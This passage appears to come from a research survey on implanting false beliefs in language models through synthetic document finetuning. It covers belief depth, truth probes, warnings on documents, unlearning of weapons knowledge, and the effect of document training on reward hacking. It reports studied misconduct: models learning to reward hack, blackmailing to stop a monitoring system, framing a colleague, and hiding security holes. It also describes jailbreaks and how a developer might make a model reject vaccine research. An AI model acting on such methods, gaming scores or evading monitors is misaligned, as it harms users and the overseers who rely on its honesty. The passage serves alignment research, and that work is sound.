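2. Have a language model pick out the key facts and, for each one, list kinds of document that might mention it, followed by ideas for particular documents.
3. Have it write the documents, then criticise and revise each one so that it agrees with the universe context.
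4. Mix the documents with ordinary web pages and fine-tune the target model on the mixture.

One claim that Slocum and colleagues implanted is that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices matching ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The universe context credits the discovery to an invented researcher, Dr Elena Marconi. It also describes an analysis of 14 million trades by an Oxford institute, brain scans from a Stanford neuroscientist, and a hedge fund whose predictions became 23% more accurate.

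The documents present the false claim as supported by good research, so they give the model no reason to doubt journals, brain scans or statistics. In principle, this avoids the problem of a model coming to regard some of a journal's reports as false and then losing trust in the journal.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 invented documents and 40,000 web pages. The invented documents averaged about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, for a total of about 20 million. Generating them cost about $80 per claim with one of Anthropic's small models and $16 with one of OpenAI's.

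The documents don't have to look real. Slocum and colleagues revised a poor set of documents in different ways. The model's belief in the false claim rose most when the new versions agreed better with the universe context and stated it more directly. Realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, though it also made the documents more generic.

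Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many distinct prompts they used to generate them. Models trained on documents that only paraphrased the universe context answered direct questions about the claim roughly as well as the others. They were worse at applying it elsewhere, which a developer who tested only direct questions would miss.

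### Keeping the claim out of unrelated answers

Training on so many documents about one subject makes a model bring that subject up too often. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and that a government advisory committee had unanimously backed it. In one of their examples, a user asks what to consider when choosing a career in health policy, and the model brings up Relyvrio. In another, a user asks for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, and the model writes a scene about the drug's trial results.

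The web pages in the training mixture reduce this habit by reminding the model that most text is about something else. Slocum and colleagues also put the marker "<DOCTAG>" at the start of every invented document, and masked it, which means that they left it out of the training score. For a document with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training reduces

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | tag, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The tag appears among the things the model sees but not among the things it has to predict. The model learns that after the tag, a document about Relyvrio is likely, and it has less reason to expect one when there is no tag. It still learns the claim itself, and uses it in ordinary conversations that contain no tag.

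With both measures, the models still mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model did. Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 also reduced these mentions, but it somewhat weakened the models' belief in the implanted claims.

This test measures only one kind of spillover. Slocum and colleagues counted any mention of the subject, accurate or not, and did not check whether answers about neighbouring subjects had become less accurate. Wang and colleagues came closer to checking this by giving their models standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. Scores hardly changed for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku or for Llama 3.3 70B. They fell sharply for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, probably because OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted only chats, so the researchers had to present each document as a chatbot's reply. Even the stable scores are weak evidence of selectivity,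 since a model trained on false cake temperatures could also get bread temperatures wrong and lose almost nothing on a broad test.

Some side effects may not appear in such scores. According to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues, SDF can weaken a model's ability to tell reality from fiction and make its preferences less stable. A model that used to choose consistently between options may choose more randomly.

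### Belief depth and four grades of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues divide belief depth into three parts. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning only indirectly related to it. Robustness is whether the belief survives the model's own scrutiny and challenges from others. Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for statements it learned to be true in the ordinary way. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted many of the behavioural tests to an implanted belief about reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is scored.

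The researchers tested 24 false claims, sorted into four grades by how strongly each one conflicts with what the model already knows. The knowledge cutoff in the table is the date at which a model's training text ends.

| Grade | Number of claims | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing in the training text |
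| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The claims graded egregious vary in plausibility. One is that bakers heat their ovens to 450°F for cakes, a mistake that a careless cookbook writer might make. Others are that some honeybees break the sound barrier and that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places.

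Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and with AlphaEdit, which rewrites weights one short statement at a time. For prompting, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 system prompts for each claim, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false version of the facts or the true one. In most tests, the resulting rates exclude answers that did not clearly fit either version.

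### Using the claim in other work

Slocum and colleagues tested how broadly models applied the false claims, using practical tasks, questions about consequences, and Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unknown quantities. For the cake claim, they asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Hotter ovens should wear out sooner, so a model that believes the claim should give a higher estimate of maintenance spending.

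Models that had received the claim through SDF or prompting usually used it in all three kinds of test, although both methods worked less well for egregious claims in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. SDF succeeded here even though none of its training documents looked like a request to write code.

The Fibonacci claim shows how the models differed. A user on a university committee asked whether a finance degree should require more psychology or more mathematics. The SDF model recommended psychology and neuroscience and cited Dr Marconi, the Stanford brain scans and the hedge fund. The prompted model gave nearly the same answer. The AlphaEdit model gave the case for each side without mentioning the invented effect.

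When asked to estimate the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance in the northeastern United States, the SDF model gave a figure of $66 million and attributed part of the demand to the invented research. The prompted model estimated $23 million and the AlphaEdit model $23.4 million. Such estimates vary for many reasons, so the judge checked the reasoning for the specific false claims instead of scoring the totals.

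The small size of AlphaEdit's changes doesn't seem to explain its failure. Slocum and colleagues also ran SDF with rank-one updates, the kind ROME makes, and still implanted strong beliefs after ten passes through the documents. Making AlphaEdit insert more rewordings of each statement didn't consistently help. A rewording such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" was too short for the model to connect with the rest of the story. Adding the missing context made the vector for the subject noisy, because it then carried information about the whole sentence.

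### Holding the belief under pressure

Prompting matched SDF as long as nobody questioned the claim. Slocum and colleagues then told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. One implanted claim was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022, when in fact they rejected it. The SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models answered that voters had defeated it.

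In a harder test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim over four turns of conversation. SDF models generally kept their belief, except on some of the egregious claims, and often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the universe context. Prompted models often conceded. In the published debate about Kansas, though, Claude Sonnet 4 mostly argued that the story was implausible and offered no vote counts or news reports, so the debate tests resistance to argument more than resistance to evidence.

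Longer reasoning also made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, and used four methods to encourage it to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. On the cake claim, the model noted that baking at 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. Across the subjects they examined, the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The beliefs may be firm, or developers may just not have trained models to use their reasoning to question what they already believe.

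The SDF models seem to have done more than play along with the false claims. Slocum and colleagues compared them with a model without SDF training that they had told to pretend each claim was true. That model went along with the claims when answering ordinary questions, but when a false answer would have caused real harm, it dropped many of the subtle and before-cutoff claims that the SDF models kept. Wang and colleagues found that SDF beliefs also survived further training on mathematics and held in other languages, although all the documents were in English.

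### Looking for the belief inside the model

A model's answers could hide what it represents as true, so Slocum and colleagues also looked at its activations. They trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, such as whether something described in an encyclopedia is a company or a plant. They then applied the probe to true and false answers about the implanted claims. They counted a model as believing a claim if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

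By this measure, SDF successfully implanted most claims, though not the most egregious ones. Prompting did too, but prompted models abandoned the same claims as soon as someone told them to reconsider. The probe must therefore respond at least partly to what a model is accepting at that moment, which is a reason not to put much weight on the result. When Slocum and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction to be sceptical, the probe's readings fell more for prompted models than for SDF models.

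The adversarial probe is a stricter test because its training data include implanted claims as well as ordinary ones. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. For each of the 60 subjects, they trained a probe to separate true from false statements about the other 59, then tested it on the one left out. A probe trained this way should find any single direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from the truth.

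Most of the claims implanted by SDF escaped detection, including all of the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff ones. The subtle and egregious claims were detected. So when SDF taught a model something false about science, rather than about recent events, the model's activations still differed from those for ordinary knowledge.

That difference may have causes other than disbelief. The true implanted claims were included to keep the probe from just recognising synthetic training text, but the false documents differed in other ways. Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction down into more interpretable features and found that it partly tracked false statements and conspiracy theories, but also whether something was hypothetical and whether it was normal or unusual. The invented documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, presumably because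 their writer presented the claim as an unexpected discovery. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, an SDF model often revealed the implanted claim. A developer could probably remove this trace by having the documents treat the claim as unremarkable.

### The inverse cube law

Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which Isaac Newton discovers a false law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r³, instead of the true one, F = Gm₁m₂/r². Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth under the false law, rather than to a quarter. After training, the model used the false law to solve a physics problem. When the researchers then showed it both universe contexts, the true and the false, and asked it to reason about which was more likely, it chose the true one.

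Slocum and colleagues saw the same split in Llama 3.3 70B. The model applied the false law in physics problems and in estimates about distant planets, but identified the law as false when they asked it to criticise a text that asserted it.

A model that examines this law has plenty of evidence against it. For a planet on a circular orbit, gravity must supply an acceleration of v²/r, where v is the planet's speed. Under an inverse cube law, v is proportional to 1/r, so the length of the year, 2πr/v, is proportional to r². Under the true law, it is proportional to r¹·⁵. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last about 27 Earth years under the false law, while the true law gives 11.9, the figure in any astronomy book. Orbits would also be unstable under the false law, because a slight push would make a planet spiral into the Sun or drift away.

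Training evidently did not remove this knowledge. The model used the false formula when asked to calculate something, but fell back on its older knowledge when asked to judge whether the formula was right. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that how much a belief shifts with context probably depends mostly on what the belief is about and less on whether a model acquired it through SDF or in ordinary training.

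Which of these answers users get depends on what they ask. Someone who asks for a calculation will get the false law. But many questions about disputed science resemble the comparison test, because users mention both sides and ask which is right. For example, a parent who has read both that vaccines cause autism and that they don't might ask the model which is true. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to make this kind of comparison, it returned to Newton's real law.

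### Obscure facts and established science

SDF worked much better on the claim about Roman concrete. Few texts discuss how ancient concrete repairs itself, and hardly any other knowledge depends on the answer. Physics textbooks, by contrast, use the inverse square law in many worked problems.

A developer can estimate in advance how hard a false claim will be to teach. Before training, Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions with a true and a false answer and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. On most tests, this probability explained roughly 60% of the variation between claims in how well SDF worked. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

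Implausible claims also need more documents. Models came to believe most claims after training on somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but belief in egregious claims kept rising after that. One egregious claim was that programmers routinely skip code under a comment telling them to ignore it. When the researchers trained repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, belief in this claim fell from 80% to 50%, while belief in more plausible claims held up. Each claim or set of claims also needs its own training run. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to avoid this by teaching a model to accept facts from its prompt, though the model abandons the resulting beliefs more easily in debate.

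Neither group of researchers tried to make a model reject a large body of research on a subject such as vaccines. The claim closest to a public scientific controversy is a subtle one, that if the Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, the rock beneath it would rise by 15 metres a year and limit sea level rise to 38 metres instead of 58. This claim is consistent with most of climate science and changes one technical quantity. Results for the other grades suggest that training would instil a claim of this kind more firmly than a flat denial that carbon dioxide warms the planet. A developer might therefore have more success with a series of modest technical falsehoods than with one sweeping claim, though nobody has tested whether the falsehoods would together produce the intended view.

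### Meeting the real evidence

A deployed model may come across the research that its training contradicted. Slocum and colleagues simulated this by making it appear that SDF models had run a web search that returned a description of the true facts. The models' belief in the implanted claim dropped substantially. The same information had less effect when it came from a user, and the least when it came in the system prompt.

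When the simulated search returned the false universe context to an untrained model, that model often adopted the false claim. For most grades of claim, the false results shifted the untrained model about as far as the true results shifted the SDF model. Detailed search results sway models whether they are true or false, so the drop doesn't show that the SDF models had kept the true belief despite their training.

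Pointing out a contradiction had little effect on SDF models, far less than documents did. When Slocum and colleagues confronted the models with facts that were inconsistent with the implanted claim, the models usually found some way to keep both, often with vague remarks about the need for "a nuanced understanding".

SDF has a serious weakness for a developer who wants a model to set evidence aside, because it gives the model false evidence without teaching it to discount real evidence. A model trained on invented vaccine studies would probably still take a genuine trial report seriously if a user pasted one in, since it would still trust scientific sources on every subject, including vaccines.

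### Documents labelled as false

The models learned from the invented documents even when these carried a warning. Slocum and colleagues added a line to the top of each document saying that it was synthetic text inserted "to make them believe something false". In another version, they also listed which parts were untrue. These warnings reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When asked about a document directly, the models could easily identify the warning and the false contents, but they seem not to have applied that ability during training.

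An instruction to pretend had a much stronger effect. Slocum and colleagues trained models on chats that began with a system prompt identifying the claims as false and telling the model to act as though they were true. Without that prompt, the trained models no longer believed any of the claims. The researchers attribute this to training having changed how the models play a role but not how they usually answer. Putting a similar instruction at the top of documents only partly prevented the models from believing the claims. Training a model to play a vaccine sceptic may therefore improve its acting without changing its beliefs.

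Mayne, McKinney and colleagues examined the effect of warnings more fully in *Negation Neglect* (2026). One false claim they tested was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024. A news report on the work, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, describes how models still accepted such claims when the training documents repeatedly denied them or came from an unreliable source. Specific corrections, such as naming the real winner, lowered the average belief rate across six claims to 39.9%.

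In an online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one commenter argued that SDF must work for somewhat surprising reasons if models also believe documents that deny the claim. If SDF relies on this quirk, it could stop working when developers train models to read more critically.

### Larger models

If stronger models were better at seeing through invented documents, SDF would become less useful over time. Slocum and colleagues tested for this by implanting six claims in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. Larger models believed the claims as strongly as smaller ones, or more strongly. The same was true of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, which they had to train on invented chats instead of documents. Wang and colleagues, who used only egregious claims, found roughly constant belief across three Claude models of increasing ability.

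Slocum and colleagues developed their method on a Llama model, and it worked somewhat less well on other families, with Gemma and Qwen scoring about 20% lower on some tests. To test whether knowing about SDF would protect a model, they first trained one on 40,000 paraphrases of the blog post in which Wang and colleagues had described SDF, then implanted the false claims. The model believed the claims just as readily. But all these models date from 2025 or earlier, and both groups caution that more capable ones might work out which of their beliefs are false.

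### Isolated claims

Slocum and colleagues note that they studied isolated factual beliefs, while many uses in AI safety would require large systems of connected beliefs. They also did not try to implant views about what is good or right. Even their most detailed universe contexts describe one discovery or event and its immediate consequences.

Research on vaccine safety includes hundreds of findings about many vaccines and illnesses, in studies that refer to one another. A universe context could summarise a rival account in a few paragraphs, but it would not mention most of those studies, and the model would still describe them as it learned to in pretraining. The developer could write a separate context for each finding, but the contexts would all have to agree, because consistency was one of the features that made the invented documents work.

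## Three uses of implanted beliefs and how they fared

A belief implanted through documents is of little use unless it changes what the model does. Researchers have looked for such changes in three applications: overwriting dangerous knowledge, shifting a model's view of disputed practices such as medical screening, and controlling what a model learns from later training. In most of these experiments, the documents changed the model's answers to direct questions but changed its other behaviour much less reliably.

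### Replacing dangerous knowledge with falsehoods

The clearest safety reason to give a model false beliefs about one science is to stop it from helping someone make a weapon. Developers already train models to refuse such requests, but users can sometimes get around that training with a prompt called a jailbreak. If the model's beliefs about the subject are false, a successful jailbreak produces a useless answer. Researchers call removing or overwriting a model's knowledge unlearning.

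Wang and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with four subjects: a poison, an illegal drug, an improvised incendiary weapon, and breaking into a high-security biological laboratory. They trained the model on documents containing false information about each one. The model still refused direct requests. When the researchers used a jailbreak with 400 examples of an assistant complying with such requests, the model almost always gave the false information instead of correct information.

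They also tried an automated jailbreak that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply. It failed on the original Haiku but worked on the trained models, which then gave the false information every time. The training may therefore have weakened the models' refusals. The trained models' score on HarmBench, a test of how well models resist harmful requests, also fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.90.

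The models seem to have kept harmless knowledge related to the false beliefs. Those with false beliefs about the drug and the poison did no worse than before on college chemistry questions. A broad test like this could miss damage to the models' knowledge of closely related subjects. Wang and colleagues found no such damage in preliminary checks, but they consider the question open.

They also don't know whether an attacker could recover the truth by comparing several answers or by giving the model a search tool. A search tool seems like a serious threat, given how much search results weakened implanted beliefs in Slocum and colleagues' tests. The true knowledge may also still be in the weights. A small amount of further training could often restore knowledge that earlier unlearning methods had suppressed, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether their method resists this.

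### Falsified documents and missing documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested implanted falsehoods in a broader field of biology and compared them with a simpler measure, keeping the dangerous material out of the training data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents by excluding any that contained at least two terms from a list typical of dangerous biology. In a less strict version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones.

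O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with harmless questions about knowledge that an attacker would also need. They dropped the questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. On the rest, the gentler filter lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 33.9%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. The MMLU score fell by only one percentage point, and scores on three tests of common sense and reading rose slightly. They also tested high-school and college biology, which a developer would want to keep, and judged the filter's effects on general abilities to be minor.

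In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from Anthropic. Filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved useful abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues expected false documents to add protection. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a weak and a strong altered version of about 24,000 documents on dangerous biology. The weak version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The strong version changed the text radically and filled it with references to high-school cell biology. They then mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of pretraining.

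They found no convincing evidence that either version improved on filtering alone. When they attacked the models by fine-tuning them on real dangerous material, the models trained on the false documents learned it slightly more slowly, at least on multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, the false documents raised scores more often than they lowered them.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false biology documents raised scores on the biology test by making the models familiar enough with the field to exploit clues in the questions. Such clues are common in WMDP-Bio, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that rewriting each document separately left the model with no coherent false account to learn. If one document gives a temperature that is too high and another gives one too low, the model doesn't learn any particular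 wrong temperature. Wang and colleagues had avoided this by generating all the documents on each subject from one universe context.

The two experiments differed in other ways too. Wang and colleagues implanted false beliefs about four narrow subjects and read what the model wrote, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to do so for a whole field and mostly checked which answer the model chose. The filtered models also had much less true knowledge to overwrite. The failure therefore doesn't rule out implanting false beliefs about a whole field, but the broad experiment is the closer comparison for a developer who wants a model to reject vaccine research.

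Filtering doesn't make a model sceptical either. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it and did well. Models trained with circuit breaking did badly even with the answer in the prompt. This method trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes dangerous text but leave them alone for harmless text. The result comes close to setting evidence aside, but the model does badly because its processing of the text is impaired, and it has learned no reason to reject what the text says. The effect also wore off quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, whereas filtering held up against 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on dangerous material.

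### Overdiagnosis, factory farming and gig work

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a disease that would never have harmed the patient, such as a very slow-growing cancer found by screening. Doctors disagree about how common it is and what to do about it, so it is more like a public controversy over evidence than the right temperature for baking a cake is. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes training models on synthetic documents about overdiagnosis, factory farming and the gig economy. The training shifted the models' sentiment on direct questions about these subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in later tasks. Such a model might speak more critically of screening but still recommend the same tests to a patient.

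In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on conversations expressing liberal or conservative opinions. The political shift was weaker on questions further from the training material, but it affected the models' behavior in a task that measured gender bias. The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than training on beliefs presented as facts.

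The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two experiments differed in subject as well as in the form of the training data. Views on taxes, guns and gender tend to go together in the text a model is trained on, so a few political opinions may be enough for it to infer the rest. That text probably includes writing by far fewer people whose worldview is built around overdiagnosis.

### Making reward hacking acceptable

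In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The scoring is often imperfect, so a model asked to write a program might get full marks by ending the program before any tests run, or by copying the expected answers into the code. This is called reward hacking. Models that learn it can go on to deceive users or undermine oversight in unrelated situations, which is a form of emergent misalignment.

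MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that they could prevent this spread by changing the prompt. When they described reward hacking as acceptable in the system prompt during training, the model still learned to do it but didn't become misaligned more broadly. This method, called inoculation prompting, resembles the control in which Betley and colleagues had users openly ask for insecure code.

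Inoculation prompting requires control over the prompts used in training. The experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* tested whether documents could protect a model in advance, before training that the developer might not control. It had five steps:

1. The researchers generated about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens in all, about a world in which AI developers welcome reward hacking because it exposes flaws in their tests. One document imitates a magazine article from 2035 on how the industry came to accept this view.
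2. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones.
3. They tested whether the model had taken on the belief, with questions, practical tasks, debates and requests to judge its own cheating.
4. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. The system prompt described two ways to cheat.
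5. They measured misconduct outside coding.

The documents appeared to have implanted the belief. The model expressed or used it more than the original Llama did on every test, including under hostile questioning. It also judged its own cheating programs more favourably and learned to cheat sooner.

The researchers measured misconduct by averaging ten scores, each between 0 and 1. Eight came from simulated conversations with an automated auditor. The other two came from tests in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules in order to expand its own role. Models trained on the documents before learning to cheat behaved worse, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs for models that learned to cheat without having seen the documents. Inoculation prompting on the original Llama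 kept misconduct near the level of models that had never learned to cheat.

Part of this gap existed before any reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the blackmail score from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds roughly 0.09 to an average of ten scores. The researchers don't know why, and they point out that critics have called this kind of scenario unrealistic. Mixing in far more ordinary text, up to 99% of the training data, did not remove the effect. It is a clear case of spillover, though perhaps one peculiar to this test. Without the blackmail test, the average scores were:

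| Stage | Original Llama | Llama trained on the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| After learning to reward hack | 0.298 | 0.432 |

Learning to cheat raised the score by 0.033 without the documents and by 0.134 with them.

The researchers wrote about 19,000 more documents to test whether documents could influence later learning at all. These described a world in which AI systems that reward hack also tend towards consequentialism, the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong. Learning to reward hack had no meaningful effect on how often the original Llama gave consequentialist answers, but it made the Llama trained on these documents clearly more consequentialist.

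So documents could create a new link between two traits, which influenced what the model learned later. But they didn't break the link between reward hacking and bad conduct in general, which pretraining had presumably already created. The researchers suspect the documents even strengthened it. The researchers call the implanted beliefs shallow because the model approved of reward hacking when asked about it, but still became misaligned when it learned to reward hack.

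This test is harder than the ones Slocum and colleagues used to measure belief depth, and the reward hacking belief largely passed theirs. It is also possible that the model believed the documents' claim that certain laboratories valued reward hacking, without accepting that its own cheating was good. The experiment used one model and one set of coding problems, and the document training was probably small compared with the training Anthropic gives Claude on its written principles.

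In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which they trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but contained no examples of it. This training could make a model reward hack more often or less often.

### Teaching a belief through first-person reactions

Developers can train a model on documents that describe the world from outside, or on things that someone with the belief would say. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) took the second approach with beliefs about the self in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They started from the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, developed by the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, which holds that a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice,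 how they explain events and whether they try.

They worked with six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. For each belief, they fine-tuned ten open models on about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions rarely named the belief. The models then took a questionnaire, written by clinicians, that offered six replies to each question, one for each belief. On kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how to explain an event, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief an average of 17% of the time before training and 14 to 24 percentage points more often afterwards.

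The belief also affected tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. Wu and colleagues gave the models factual questions with "I don't know" as one of the options. On questions that both versions could answer correctly without that option, models trained to believe they were incapable chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained to believe they were capable. The training hardly changed what the models knew, and it didn't produce emergent misalignment. At most 0.1% of answers to the standard test questions were misaligned.

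Wu and colleagues also trained models on the same sentences presented in different ways, which bears on the difference between documents and conversations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift on kinds of question not used in training was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Two other models showed the same order. Presenting a belief as material about someone else weakened its spread by up to half but did not stop it.

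These were beliefs about the self, and the training data contained no scientific claims. Wu and colleagues also didn't test whether the beliefs survived contrary evidence.

### Why documents affect some tasks and not others

The overdiagnosis and reward hacking results both seem at first to contradict Slocum and colleagues' finding that models use implanted claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

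The model in the reward hacking experiment also used the implanted belief in practical tasks. The failure was in how the belief affected what the model learned from later training on a related behaviour, which Slocum and colleagues had not measured. A model can apply a belief whenever a task calls for it and still generalise from new training as its pretraining would lead it to.

The results on practical tasks may conflict because the implanted claims differ in kind. A program for a smart oven needs a temperature, and the false claim includes one. The view that doctors overdiagnose doesn't specify which test to leave out for a particular patient. If the documents had included the claim that a certain scan does more harm than good in people under 60, the model might have changed its recommendations.

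How researchers score the answers could also matter. Slocum and colleagues usually exclude unclear answers from the belief rates they report. Suppose that, of a model's 100 answers, 24 rely on the false claim, 6 on the true one and 70 on neither. Excluding the 70 gives a belief rate of 80%, while counting them gives 24%. A researcher who compared the model's average behaviour before and after training might see only a small change in the same answers.

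How firmly a model holds the opposing view does not fully explain these results. In the unlearning experiment, the false recipes almost always replaced what the model already knew. Wang and colleagues also implanted the claim that reviewers skip code under an "ignore" comment, then told the model to hide security holes in users' code. The model sometimes added such comments, although it nearly always recognised the claim as false when comparing it with the true account. Putting the claim in the system prompt had the same effect. As with the inverse cube law, the model acted on a claim that it rejected when asked. In the reward hacking experiment, by contrast, the model endorsed a claim that did not control its later learning.

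The form of the training data probably also matters, as the worksheet experiment suggests. A developer who wants a model's rejection of vaccine research to affect its advice might do better to train it on conversations in which the assistant dismisses the studies than on articles that criticise them. But in Wu and colleagues' experiment, training on reactions to events as ordinary as a late bus also made models less willing to answer factual questions. An assistant trained to say that it doesn't trust vaccine trials could become less willing to rely on other trials.

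## Switching a false fact on and off with a tag in the prompt

With ordinary SDF, a safety researcher who wants to test fifty false beliefs may have to train fifty versions of the same model. Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger tried to avoid this in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) by training one model to believe whatever an operator writes inside a "facts" tag in its system prompt, and to return to its ordinary knowledge when the tag is gone. This is the most direct attempt so far to let an operator turn on a false belief at will. They call the method prompt-conditioned SDF and intend it for research rather than for models in public use.

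### Training a model to trust the tag

The method takes the usual recipe for invented documents and adds the fact itself to the prompt:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 10,280 false facts in 31 domains, from medicine and earth science to roads and video games. They cover the same four grades of plausibility that Slocum and colleagues used, in equal numbers, and each has a true counterpart.
2. For each fact, a stronger Claude model described a world in which it was true, and another wrote up to 500 documents set in that world. Some documents state the fact outright, while others take it for granted or mention it in passing.
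3. Sutradhar and Roger placed each document after a system prompt with its own fact in the tag. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights, to predict the document.

One tag contains the claim that a space probe found that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had vanished. The document that follows is a short lament titled "Goodbye to the Great Red Spot".

The training loss covers only the document, not the tag, just as it excluded the fixed marker that Slocum and colleagues put before their documents. Their marker contained no information about the claim, so the model had to store the claim in its weights. Here the model can read the claim in the tag instead.

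Suppose the Jupiter document describes the spot in the past tense, and the model gives the word "was" a probability of 1% if it relies on what it has learned about astronomy and 50% if it accepts the tag. Training penalises each word by the negative logarithm of its probability, so accepting the tag cuts the penalty for "was" from −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 to −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.7. Memorising the false fact about Jupiter would cut the penalty by as much, but would not help with a document about the founding of Apple. A habit of accepting the tag helps with every document, so it should become more useful as the number of facts grows.

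Adding documents about the same facts helped less. The model accepted 44% of the unseen false facts in the tag after training on only 40 facts with one document each, up from 30% before training. It accepted 57% with 500 documents per fact, hardly more than with 100.

The training may build on a mechanism models already have. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) describes models trained to answer either from the prompt or from memory, for instance when a prompt places Paris in England. In each model, a single direction in one layer encoded whether the model was following the prompt or its memory. The same direction could be used to switch between the two in related models that had never had this training.

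### Keeping the effect inside the tag

Sutradhar and Roger also trained the model with true facts in the tag, because if the tag only ever contained falsehoods, the model might learn to treat it as a sign that what follows is untrue. To keep its other answers from changing, they added ordinary questions, including mathematics problems, with the tag empty or filled with something irrelevant, and trained the model to give the original model's answers.

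Conversations made up only 5.6% of the 526,740 training examples in the main run, but the switch depended on them. Models trained on documents alone became more credulous in general, scoring at most 0.57 for belief with the tag and at least 0.56 without it. This fits the earlier calculation about journals, in which false reports on one subject reduced trust selectively only if the reader also saw true reports on another.

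Sutradhar and Roger also tried three learning rates, which set how far each batch of examples moves the weights. All three produced the same belief when the tag was present, but only the lowest left the model's answers unchanged when the tag was absent.

### How much of the tag the model believes

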